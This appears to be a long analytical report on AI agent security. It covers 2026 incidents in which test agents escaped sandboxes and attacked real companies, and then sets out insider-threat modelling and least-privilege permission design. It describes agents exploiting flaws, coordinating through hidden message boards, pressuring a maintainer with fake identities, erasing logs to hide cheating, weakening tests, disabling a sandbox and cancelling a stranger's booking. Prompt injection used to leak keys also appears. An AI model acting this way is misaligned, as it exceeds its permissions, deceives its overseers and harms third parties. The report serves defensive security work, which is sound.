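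The research model may have stopped by chance, since it kept attacking in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 responded more to clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and attacked much less often when it saw them. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The false statement in the prompt gave the models an excuse to attack, but they also kept relying on it despite evidence against it.

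Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. It blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had given Meta's model internet access, according to CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Mann identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had made changes to the hacked company's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) asked Meta in a letter how it contains its models and who may authorise weaker safeguards for a test.

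Google's case happened earlier but became public later. In September the company confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, again during a test run by Irregular. Gemini reportedly took no data (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Most of the public information about the Meta and Google cases comes from brief statements and news reports, so it is hard to judge how the models reasoned or when they could have known that the targets were real.

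The three developers' cases share a supplier, so they are weaker evidence that open connections are common across the industry than three independent cases would be. The Next Web (2026) describes the Meta case as the same fault that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. The cases do show that three large developers relied on an outside company's isolation without confirming that it worked. Anthropic accepts that checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them would have helped expose the problem sooner.

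### Internet access on purpose at AISI

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35.

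In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

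AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI responded far more quickly than OpenAI, although the monitoring was general-purpose and the agents had already been active for three days.

AISI first allowed internet access for earlier, less capable models, and acknowledges that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough. The first unsanctioned actions came four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed its incident. OpenAI responded that there had been ambiguities in how each side expected the tests to run, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

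### A flaw, a wrong setting or too much permission

| Case | What gave the agents a way out | When they acted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unknown flaws in the package mirror | May to July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion; OpenAI found the link on 20 July |
| Anthropic | Configuration error in a partner's test environment | January to July | Anthropic searched old transcripts in July and August |
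| Meta | Configuration error by the same partner | Date not public | Meta disclosed it on 5 August |
| Google | Configuration error in a test run by the same partner | May | The Wall Street Journal reported it in September |
| AISI | Permission that was too broad | 25 to 28 July | AISI's security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July |

Only OpenAI's agents needed an unknown flaw, or zero-day, to get out. Their escape was the hardest to prevent because nobody can patch a flaw they don't know about. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from the research environment and reduced outbound connections. An open connection is much easier to deal with, because a tester can check for one before the run by trying to reach an outside address. At AISI nothing had malfunctioned, so somebody had to reconsider whether the agents should have the access at all.

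The OpenAI case involved two problems besides the flaws. A shared credential gave the agents more access than they needed, and through it they had a message board before they first got out of the sandbox. Letting the run continue on 27 June was a failure of judgement that a better sandbox would not have corrected.

Many of the agents in these cases were stuck on their tasks. OpenAI's were mostly working on tasks that no model had ever solved. In two of Anthropic's incidents, Claude had trouble reaching its fictional target before it turned to real ones. In the January incident, it broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Errors in some of AISI's prompts led agents to believe they could not solve the task within the rules. Testers can therefore remove one cause by checking that each task is solvable and giving the agent a way to quit. They cannot rely on this alone,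 because in some of AISI's runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and still went after real targets.

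## Deciding what kind of attacker an agent could be

In a threat model, a team decides before it builds a sandbox what its agent might attempt and how skilled the agent might be. OpenAI lists the risks it had in mind when it designed the network controls for its research sandboxes: uncontrolled outbound traffic, the use of prohibited destinations, and poor records of what a model did on the network. The list does not include an agent breaking into the package mirror, or agents working together to do so.

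### A threat model for the invoicing agent

Besides assets, access and abilities, the threat model for the invoicing agent has to cover the worst credible outcome and what could cause the agent to do harm.

The list of things to protect already includes source code, customer data and outside networks. It should also include the correctness of the invoicing code, because one changed account number could send customers' payments to a stranger.

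The company also has to consider what its other systems do with the agent's output. Many companies automatically test every proposed change, so even if an agent is only allowed to propose changes, its code runs on the test server with that server's permissions. OpenAI's agents used this route at Hugging Face by opening a draft change to a private repository, where the automatic checks ran their code.

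A list of the systems an agent can reach can still be too coarse. CoSAI (2026) describes an Australian case in which a consumer's AI assistant, built on Claude, was trying to book a gym class. The booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and the assistant cancelled a stranger's. The assistant had permission to use the booking system, so isolation would not have helped. CoSAI concludes that permissions should specify whose data an agent may act on, and up to what limit. The invoicing agent, for example, may need to change the tests and the rounding code but has no reason to touch payment details.

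Harm could start in several ways:

| Cause | Example in the invoicing job |
|---|---|
| Outside manipulation | A library's documentation hides an instruction to upload the configuration files |
| Error | The agent misreads the tax rules and proposes code that undercharges foreign customers |
| Reward hacking | The agent cannot repair the rounding code, so it rewrites the test to accept wrong totals |
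| Misaligned goal | Across many jobs, the agent pursues something its operators do not want, such as keeping access for later |

The cause of an agent's misbehaviour affects how hard it is likely to try to get past a barrier. An agent that has misread the tax rules has no particular reason to try to get round a refusal from the server. Manipulation, reward hacking and misaligned goals can all give an agent such a reason, so the company should design its barriers with those three causes in mind.

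An outcome is credible if agents have already taken similar steps elsewhere. The invoicing agent could get stuck, break through the mirror to the internet, and use a leaked credential to attack another company, as OpenAI's agents did. It could also hide harmful code in a proposed change, and if the reviewer missed the code, it would reach every customer.

The company can leave out theft of the model, because it rents the model and the weights are on the supplier's servers. Even in the Hugging Face intrusion, the model stayed on OpenAI's servers and ran commands elsewhere, as the threat-modelling consultant Adam Shostack points out in *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident*.

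### Treating the agent as an insider

CoSAI argues that an agent should be modeled as an insider threat, because it can already read secrets and change code. The term "insider" describes the agent's access and capability, not its intentions, so it covers both a well-meaning agent that bypasses a control to finish its task and one that an outsider has turned against its operator.

Governments have long experience with human insiders. Steve Kelly (2025), a retired FBI special agent, described the US approach in *Control & Computer Security*, a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. He divided the approach into what happens before, during and after an incident.

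Investigators vet people before they get access, sometimes going back to the age of 18 and talking to neighbours. Vetting continues after hiring, because a trustworthy employee may later run into debt or come to resent the organisation. An agent can change much more suddenly, when its supplier updates the model. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. Both versions had the same name, so a company that vets models by name may have vetted a weaker version than the one it is using.

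Kelly next assumes that vetting has failed and an insider is already there. US agencies have small insider-threat teams that can see records from across the organisation and search them for anomalies. Kelly recommends giving such a team some independence from the security department, for the same reason that companies separate their audit committees. Similarly, the engineers who depend on the invoicing agent should not be the only people who read its logs.

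Shlegeris mentions that Edward Snowden got passwords from colleagues by saying he needed them for work. Kelly says most minor rule violations come from people trying to get their jobs done, and Shlegeris replies that these make malicious activity harder to spot. Agents present the same problem, since a blocked request may only mean that somebody forgot to grant a permission.

After an incident, an organisation usually takes away the suspect's access. According to Shlegeris, the FBI moved Robert Hanssen, a mole in its own ranks, to a post without sensitive information before arresting him. With an agent, every copy is suspect at once, which Shlegeris compares to suspecting all of your employees. If the company's support and payroll agents run on the same model as the invoicing agent, the company may have to stop them too, so its response plan needs a way to answer customers and pay staff without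 them.

### How agents compare with human hackers

The best models no longer fit the usual assumption that few attackers can find a zero-day and turn it into a working attack, and that those few save it for valuable targets. A medium-sized company relies on this assumption when it concentrates on known flaws. The evidence against it is stronger for some skills than for others.

An attacker might find a flaw by noticing, for example, that a program mishandles an unusually long file name. Exploiting the flaw means using it to gain control over the program. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic split exploitation into two stages. The attacker first gains limited powers, such as reading a piece of memory, and then combines them into a complete attack. The researchers were most concerned that Mythos Preview could do both.

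Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found clearer evidence of a gain in exploiting flaws than in finding them. The review combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months. At 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws in May were 262 percent above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in model use for the search, so more spending may explain much of the rise.

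Reports from users also differed. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers at finding flaws, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. In curl, a heavily checked software library, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had reportedly already used several other AI scanners, which suggests that earlier models had found most of curl's flaws.

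An agent that is good only at exploiting flaws is still dangerous, because it can use flaws that others have published. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents found that their machine had a recently disclosed Linux flaw, fetched a public exploit and adapted it. If the invoicing company is slow to install updates, its agent won't have to discover new flaws.

These are the main results from 2026:

| Test | Task | Yardstick | Result |
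|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's narrow suite | Find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems | Time a human expert needs, up to 12 hours | Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more, every time |
| The Last Ones (AISI) | Attack a small, undefended company network | All 32 steps | Mythos Preview 6 of 10 runs; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| ExploitGym | Exploit a known flaw | 898 flaws | GPT-6 Astra 42.4% |
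| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find zero-days in real software and hardware | Levels from Easy to Elite | GPT-6 Astra 63% on Easy, 30% on Medium, 39% on Hard, none on Elite |
| Zero Energy (AISI) | Break into a better-secured simulated company network | Full completion | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12 runs |

The narrow suite has the clearest human baseline. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of tasks models could complete with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly a sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did so well that the suite could hardly measure them. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and AISI has few timings for those, so the results do not show how the models would compare with people on a project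 of several weeks.

Cost comparisons have also gone out of date quickly. After AISI first reported in April that Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, Bowley (2026) calculated in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* that a human expert would do the same job more cheaply, quickly and reliably. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported success on a harder network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models from the Hugging Face intrusion, had failed every attempt. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. A professional tester would charge far more for the same hours, so Bowley's argument no longer holds, though it may well have been right in April.

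The Zero Energy result has limits too. AISI had disabled the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9 explains. AISI's earlier simulated networks, which it calls ranges, were also much easier to attack than a defended network would be. AISI notes that they lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and did not penalise a model for setting off alerts.

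Scores can also depend heavily on which flaws a test contains. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of OpenAI's figures, reports that the model scored 100 percent on the ExploitBench benchmark but only 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have learned about some of the older flaws in training. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the same model did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Tasks that look hard to people may not be hard for a model, so the company cannot assume an attack is too difficult for an agent just because its own engineers would struggle with it.

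There is less evidence from real, defended networks. OpenAI's agents got deep into Hugging Face before its defenders found them and cut off their access. The journalist Alexander Martin reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that in most of the summer's cases, the models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. These break-ins demonstrate less skill than the benchmarks do. Until recently, the models also relied on their users for some of the skill. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that results depended on people directing the models and checking their findings. The Astra models, by contrast, solved Zero Energy without human help.

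In the threat model, the company should assume that the invoicing agent can exploit any known flaw it can reach, and that it might find an unknown one in the mirror or the container. The company should plan for the ability that testers measured without safeguards. OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold. A model can meet this threshold by developing working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. OpenAI has since strengthened the released model's refusals, and reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusals are a useful layer of protection, but the tests measure how the model responds to people who ask for help with hacking, and the invoicing agent might start hacking when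 nobody has asked.

### Patience, fear, motive, accomplices and experience

Defenders also rely on attackers having limited time and attention. They leave minor flaws unrepaired because few people would take the time to combine several of them. Epoch AI reports that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both saw Mythos Preview turn minor flaws into serious ones by chaining them. CoSAI counts 17,600 attacker actions at Hugging Face in four and a half days, or almost three a minute around the clock. How long an agent can keep trying depends mainly on its budget. AISI found that performance on its ranges would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes. The company can therefore partly restore the limit that defenders rely on by setting a strict spending limit for the invoicing job in advance.

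Fear of punishment deters many people who could steal from their employer. An agent has no salary, reputation or liberty to lose, and nothing in the 2026 cases suggests that legal consequences restrained one. Agents do sometimes try to avoid detection. According to CoSAI, an agent in AISI's test rewrote a project's change history when someone challenged it. OpenAI found that its models had tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automatic grader, but saw little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers. This fits their training, in which the consequence that mattered was a low score. Warning an agent about dismissal or prosecution in its instructions is therefore of little use, but reliably detecting cheating during training could help.

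Human insider-threat teams look for motives such as debt, resentment or contact with a foreign government, but they can't profile an agent this way. The gym assistant was trying to get someone into a class, and the agents in the hacking tests were trying to finish their tasks. According to CoSAI, an agent crosses a boundary because the boundary stands between it and its goal. Profiling the task is therefore more useful than profiling the agent. OpenAI found that agents probed its infrastructure especially often when expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. If the package mirror goes down while the invoicing agent is working, the company should pause the job or watch it more closely. Profiling tasks will miss an agent that has a hidden goal of its own and behaves the same way whatever its task.

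Many controls require two people to cooperate before either can do serious harm. For example, one employee enters a payment and another approves it. The control works because a dishonest employee has to find an accomplice and risk exposure. OpenAI's agents used a shared folder to find accomplices. When OpenAI replaced the mirror, the agents rebuilt their message board by putting messages in directory names. They then developed rules for sorting messages, sharing tools and settling conflicts between agents. OpenAI thinks this behaviour came from training in which models used an official tool to work together. In one training run behind the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

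The invoicing company should therefore not count a second copy of the agent as an independent reviewer. Two copies of one model may make the same mistake even if they never communicate. A human reviewer is still independent of the agent, and a different model that has no way to communicate with the agent is probably partly independent.

Human attackers learn from each other's successes, but they need time to study and practise a technique. At Hugging Face, other agents reproduced one agent's method of extracting files and shared a credential that it had exposed. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model also found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the mirror's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Defenders therefore have to remove any keys and code that agents leave behind, as well as repair the flaw.

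Agents learn less reliably within a single run. In the SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, a summary of a late-July panel, the security instructor Joshua Wright notes that the agents at Hugging Face kept repeating the same actions. He also expects public reports about the incident to become training data for later models, so defences that recognise known attack patterns will go out of date sooner.

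### What is easier with an agent than with an employee

Employers can test their staff in some ways. US airport security officials send banned items through their own checkpoints, and many companies send their employees fake phishing emails. But Kelly would consider it highly unusual to try to tempt a randomly chosen employee into leaking secrets. Investigators would normally need reasonable suspicion first, and they have to avoid entrapment, which means inducing someone to commit an offence they were not otherwise inclined to commit. Kelly notes that AI models, unlike employees, have no constitutional rights.

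The company can therefore tempt the invoicing agent as often as it likes. It can leave a fake payroll credential in the working folder, make the tests impossible to pass, and run the job a thousand times. Shlegeris points out that elaborate tests are more worthwhile with AI systems because their owners get so much work out of each one, and compares a model to an employee who lives for a million years, whose employer could justify devoting a thousand person-years to sting operations.

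Investigators can also rerun an agent from the moment before an incident, which is impossible with a human suspect. If the company saved the container and the transcript, it can restart the agent at that point with one piece of evidence changed, as Anthropic did in its September assessment. Investigators need many reruns and the same version of the model, which a supplier may have withdrawn.

An agent is also easy to pause, at least while the operator still controls the machines it runs on. Unlike a suspended employee, who may hire a lawyer or warn an accomplice, a paused agent does nothing. An agent's written reasoning can also be useful evidence. OpenAI found that its models very explicitly described their attempts to deceive the grader. Human insiders rarely leave such notes, but agents do not always write down their real reasons.

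All these advantages depend on the agent behaving the same way in tests as at work, and some models can recognise a test. A company that rents its model should also keep its own snapshots and find out how long the supplier will offer the current version.

### What practitioners disagree about

Security practitioners' descriptions of the Hugging Face intrusion sound incompatible. On the SANS panel, Wright saw no new techniques in it. The agents escaped a sandbox, gained higher privileges, moved between machines and stole credentials, all of which human attackers have done for decades. Wright also judged the execution well below that of the best human attackers. OpenAI, however, calls the agents' abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape" and says organisations should stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction.

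These claims are compatible, because Wright describes the techniques and OpenAI describes the limits on the attacker. The agents did use previously unknown flaws, but exploiting an unknown flaw is an old technique. OpenAI also writes that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took both positions within about a week. In late November, it said that attackers using AI agents were exploiting no "new or novel" weaknesses, as Alexander Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The NCSC then responded to the Zero Energy result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The invoicing company needs much the same controls as before, but it can no longer leave a gap open on the assumption that nobody would bother to look for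 it.

Wright's low opinion of the agents' skill applies to the models of July and partly reflects how much noise they made. Rob T. Lee, another panellist, pointed out that nobody had told the agents to be stealthy. Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance saw one new behaviour in the incident, swarming, in which many agents attack in many places at once. This contradicts Wright only if swarming counts as a technique.

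Ciaran Martin, who directs the SANS Cyber Leaders Network, called the incident a testing and containment failure. In Martin's view, the model did not go rogue, because it followed its instructions, though it should not have been able to carry them out. Katie Moussouris makes a similar claim in Luta Security's *OpenFace*, although the article also says the agent "went rogue".

The evidence supports only part of this view. Testing and containment did fail, and such failures can be fixed. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI resumed most of its tests after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reviewing the design of the tests. But OpenAI had told its agents to exploit particular flaws, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that agents had recognised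 in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. "It did what it was told" is true only if the instruction was to get the flag by any means. A developer that accepts Martin's description may fix the sandbox without changing the training.

Shostack objects to attributing human motives to the agents. Early news coverage said that an agent had left notes for future versions of itself. Shostack suggested that the notes might have helped the agent keep track of its work, since a model can only process a limited amount of text at once. OpenAI's later findings partly support this. In training, agents often began writing notes as memory or to test a system, and other agents then found the notes and inferred that they were not alone. But some notes were clearly messages to others, such as the request in May for a missing file. Although CoSAI also writes about "a model that wants to escape",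 its definition of an insider avoids the problem by leaving out intent.

Practitioners disagree about whether such incidents will keep happening. Ciaran Martin warned against extrapolating from circumstances that should rarely recur. The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that goals expressed in human language always leave something out, so agents will keep finding unwanted ways to reach them. He adds that smaller models with better harnesses could have done the same.

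The evidence so far favours Schneier. CoSAI reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, left a test sandbox in August to fetch benchmark answers. The gym assistant was an ordinary consumer product, so a hacking test with the safeguards turned off cannot explain its behaviour. Criminals are also using agents now. In July, Mogull said that no adversary had yet deliberately directed a frontier model with these abilities. By November, the NCSC was reporting that attackers had used agent software in incidents across several sectors, often with cheap open models.

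Schneier goes further and calls all attempts at control futile, including export controls, mandatory kill switches and limits on who may use a model. That argument is about stopping other people from running dangerous models, so it does not apply to the invoicing company's own agent, which runs on the company's machines with only the permissions the company gives it.

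## Limiting what an agent is allowed to do

How much harm the invoicing agent can do depends largely on how precisely the company states the agent's permissions. "The agent may use the invoicing repository" does not specify which files the agent may change, for how long, on whose behalf, or what it may pass on to another agent. Guidance from the US, Singapore and China now recommends least privilege for agents, according to Bengio and colleagues, although it is not yet enforceable regulation.

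**Authentication** establishes who is making a request. **Authorisation** determines whether that party may do what it asks. **Delegation** passes some of one party's authority to another, as when the engineer lets the agent propose changes on the engineer's behalf. Many company systems check a password once and then trust every action until the user logs out. CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) rejects this approach for agents because their behaviour and circumstances can change quickly within a session.

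### From identity to revocation

The quickest way to connect an agent to a company's systems is to let it log in as the engineer who uses it. But every change the agent makes then appears in the logs as the engineer's, and nobody can cut off the agent without locking out the engineer. CoSAI therefore wants each agent to have its own identity, and each running copy to have a separate one derived from the agent's code, configuration and policy. At OpenAI, many agents shared one credential for the package mirror. If each copy of the invoicing agent has its own identity, the company can tell which copy left a file on the mirror and stop only that one.

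For riskier work, the company can tie the agent's identity to a signed list of its code and model version, and check the agent against that list when it starts. If the company rents its model, it can check its own harness this way but has to trust what the supplier says about the model.

An identity gives the agent no authority by itself. The company next writes permissions, each of which binds together a principal (who is acting, and for whom), an action, a resource and a condition. For the invoicing job, one of them could be:

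| Part | Permission |
|---|---|
| Principal | This run of the coding agent, acting for the engineer |
| Action | Read files and propose changes |
| Resource | The tests and the rounding code in the invoicing repository |
| Condition | Only while the job is open, and for two hours at most |

The agent then needs a credential that carries this permission. CoSAI recommends a token exchange, in which the harness presents the engineer's login token to an authorisation server and receives a new one that covers only this job, names both the agent and the engineer, and expires soon. The engineer's own token would give the agent access to everything the engineer can reach, and it would not show a service whether the engineer or the agent had sent it.

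The agent does not have to hold even this token, because a proxy outside the sandbox can keep it and add it to approved requests. Some cloud platforms also bind a credential to one runtime environment, so a copy is useless elsewhere. Hugging Face lacked some of these protections in July. According to CoSAI, a fixed database password and a reusable key to its private network let the intruding agents get further.

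Every service that receives a request has to check it, including the last one in the chain. In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) propose pairing each agent with a separate program, called a sidecar, that intercepts everything the agent sends. The sidecar can allow a request, remove sensitive parts of it, refuse it or refer it to a person. Agents start with no access and receive permissions for each task that specify a destination, a type of data and a purpose. Fixed rules decide the clear cases, and a model can help with those that depend on context, such as whether a restaurant-booking service should receive a medical detail. This is a reference design, and its firm guarantees cover only the fixed rules.

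When the task ends, the company revokes the token. The token still needs an expiry time, because some services verify its signature without checking whether anyone has revoked it. If tokens last 15 minutes, a failed revocation leaves the agent with at most 15 minutes of access. The company also has to remove anything the agent created that has its own access, such as a user account or a scheduled job. OpenAI's responders found an unauthorised account on the package mirror, and revoking the agents' original credentials would not have closed it.

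Much of this has no settled standard. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) lists delegated authority and access control at scale among the long-term questions for agents. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked whether an agent's identity should last beyond one task, and how to issue and revoke its keys (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). The centre is still collecting comments and has yet to draft a project description, according to its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

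### The gym booking

In August 2026, Australian media reported that an AI assistant had cancelled a stranger's gym reservation. The assistant ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and its owner, whom the media called Andrew, had asked it to book his classes. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) explains that it found a way around the gym's restrictions and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waitlist. The booking system did not check who was cancelling, so the assistant removed the person at the top of the list, and Andrew moved from fourth place to third. When he asked the assistant to undo the change, it could not add the other person back.

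The story rests mainly on Andrew's own account. Many readers were suspicious because he works for a company that sells AI products, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*. But the flaw he described is common in web services, and the case is a useful example even if some details are wrong.

The booking system in effect applied the permission in the middle column. The one on the right would have protected the stranger:

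| Part | What the system allowed | What it should have allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Andrew's account | The assistant, acting for Andrew |
| Action | Cancel | Cancel |
| Resource | Any reservation | Reservations that belong to Andrew |
| Condition | None | Andrew has confirmed this cancellation |

The change to the resource protects the stranger's place, and the condition protects Andrew from an assistant that cancels his own classes by mistake. A similar condition limiting bookings to the period the gym permits would have stopped the assistant from reserving classes months ahead.

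The gym's server is the best place for this check because it records who owns each reservation. Andrew could have approximated the check with a gateway between the assistant and the gym that fetched the list of his reservations and blocked requests to cancel any others. That would work without the gym's help, but somebody would have to build a gateway for every service the assistant uses.

A sandbox could not have distinguished the cancellation from a booking, because both go to the same system over the same connection. A rule about which servers the assistant may contact would have blocked both or neither.

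Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that this was a "textbook alignment failure". Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, said that the latest models from the top developers usually reject such behaviour. Both may be right, but a gym cannot choose which model its members use, so its server has to refuse the request whatever the model does.

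### Passing authority to other agents

A coding agent can start subagents to handle parts of a job. CoSAI requires a subagent's authority to be equal to or narrower than its parent's in resources, actions and constraints. A subagent with all of its parent's authority satisfies this rule, but it violates least privilege if its part of the job needs less.

Suppose the invoicing tests fail only on certain old invoices, which the company keeps in an archive. The engineer lets the coding agent read the invoices from March. The coding agent starts a subagent to find totals with rounding errors, and the subagent sends a query to the archive. The archive is an old service that can grant access only to everything it holds, for a day at a time.

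| Party | Action | Data | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Read, change | All invoices | None |
| Coding agent | Read | March invoices | Two hours |
| Subagent | Read | Totals of March invoices | 20 minutes |
| Narrowest permission the archive can grant | Read | All invoices | 24 hours |

Authority narrows correctly from the engineer to the subagent. The archive's permission is also within the engineer's authority, so the archive would accept a request carrying the engineer's token. But that permission exceeds the subagent's authority in both data and time, so the authorisation server must refuse to issue it, which CoSAI calls failing closed.

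Issuing the broad permission and telling the subagent to look only at the totals for March would make the limit depend on the subagent following an instruction. A better solution is a small gateway that holds the archive's credential, runs the query and returns only the March totals. The gateway becomes part of the trusted computing base, so the company has to review its code carefully. For a single job, it may be less work for the engineer to export the totals by hand.

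CoSAI also recommends a maximum length for such chains. If the company revokes the coding agent's authority, the subagent's should end too. This is harder to guarantee when the next agent in the chain belongs to another organisation. The company can then limit what it hands over and for how long, but it cannot control how the other organisation divides the work.

### Why an agent is harder to limit than a phone app

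An Android developer builds an app for a fixed set of tasks and selects its permissions from a list. The user can review the permissions at installation, and an analyst can read the code to find out why the app needs the camera. An agent receives its task in ordinary language after installation, and there is no finished program to analyse.

Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent using GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The user asks the agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The narrowest workable policy lets the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, so the agent needs to read the discussion but no longer needs to write anything. If issue 745 depends on another issue, a good summary may require access to that one too, and nobody could have known this from the request.

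The operator could clear the agent's memory and work out new permissions for every request. This is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned. If the operator keeps the memory, it may contain text that an outsider wrote on the issue page, and that text could influence which permissions the agent gets next (a form of prompt injection).

Choosing where to apply a rule is also hard. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks cannot easily limit the agent to a single item on a website, such as issue 745. A research system called ceLLMate applies its rules to the messages that the browser sends to the website, because these show what each click would do. But ceLLMate relies on information from the website's developers, who may have little reason to provide it.

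### Fixed permissions, generated permissions and human approval

*Fixed permissions* are those an administrator writes before the agent starts. Staff can read them, test them and explain any refusal. They suit the invoicing job because its needs are much the same each time. They work badly for a general assistant, whose administrator must choose between a broad policy that allows too much and a narrow one that keeps blocking legitimate work.

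Fixed permissions also fail when their author misjudges what a command can do. Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but exempted a common tool for testing network connections. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent use that tool to leak secret keys, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*. CoSAI describes research in which Claude Code ran a forbidden program by using a different path to it. When the sandbox blocked that path, the agent turned off the sandbox. The principle of fail-safe defaults calls for a list of permitted programs rather than forbidden ones. The agent also should not have been able to change its own restrictions.

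*Generated permissions* are meant to fit each task. A model reads the request and writes a policy, which ordinary software then enforces. Even if the enforcement is completely reliable, the policy may be wrong. *Systems Problem* points out that existing systems generally rely on the model's translation of the request into a policy without validating it. If the translation is correct, the policy permits exactly what the request permits in every situation the agent could reach. Nobody can check this directly, because requests contain words such as "sensitive" whose meaning depends on context.

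Even a short request can be ambiguous. "Fix the invoicing tests" might mean that the agent may edit the tests, or that it should repair the code until the tests pass. If the generated policy allows edits to the tests, the agent could reward hack by weakening them instead of fixing the code.

The researchers propose three lines of work: agreeing on definitions of terms such as "trusted site", possibly restricting the form of requests or policies so that they can be checked more reliably, and establishing a limit on how far a translated policy can depart from the request. These remain open problems, but a company can reduce the damage from a bad translation. An administrator sets a fixed outer limit on permissions, and the model selects a subset for each job using only the engineer's message. A bad selection can then do no more harm than the fixed policy would have allowed. The model may remove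 permissions during the job without asking, because a narrower policy keeps every earlier prohibition in force, but adding a permission requires approval from a person or a fixed rule.

*Human approval* works best for a few consequential actions. CoSAI recommends it for irreversible or high-impact actions. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), responded to the gym case by advising people to review and approve what their agents do, particularly where other users or outside services may be involved. An approval request would have helped Andrew only if it had shown him whose place the assistant was about to cancel, which a prompt such as "Cancel reservation 8841?" would not have done.

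Requiring approval for every action is impractical. If the invoicing agent makes 200 tool calls and the engineer spends 15 seconds on each, approvals take 50 minutes. An engineer who has just approved 199 harmless requests is also unlikely to read the last one carefully. This approval fatigue makes a control look stronger than it is. Bengio and colleagues describe OpenAI's suggestion of giving users a ledger of the agent's actions, so that they can audit its work without approving each step. A ledger suits actions that someone can reverse. Andrew learned what his assistant had done from its message, when it was too late to reverse it.

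*Systems Problem* argues for these methods using case studies and does not measure rates of blocked harm, lost work or careless approvals. It examines 11 attacks on real agent products and attributes six partly to excessive permissions and two partly to human weaknesses, such as approving something without understanding it. In all 11, information also went somewhere it should not have, which limits on access do not always prevent. The researchers selected these cases, so the counts do not show how common each failure is.

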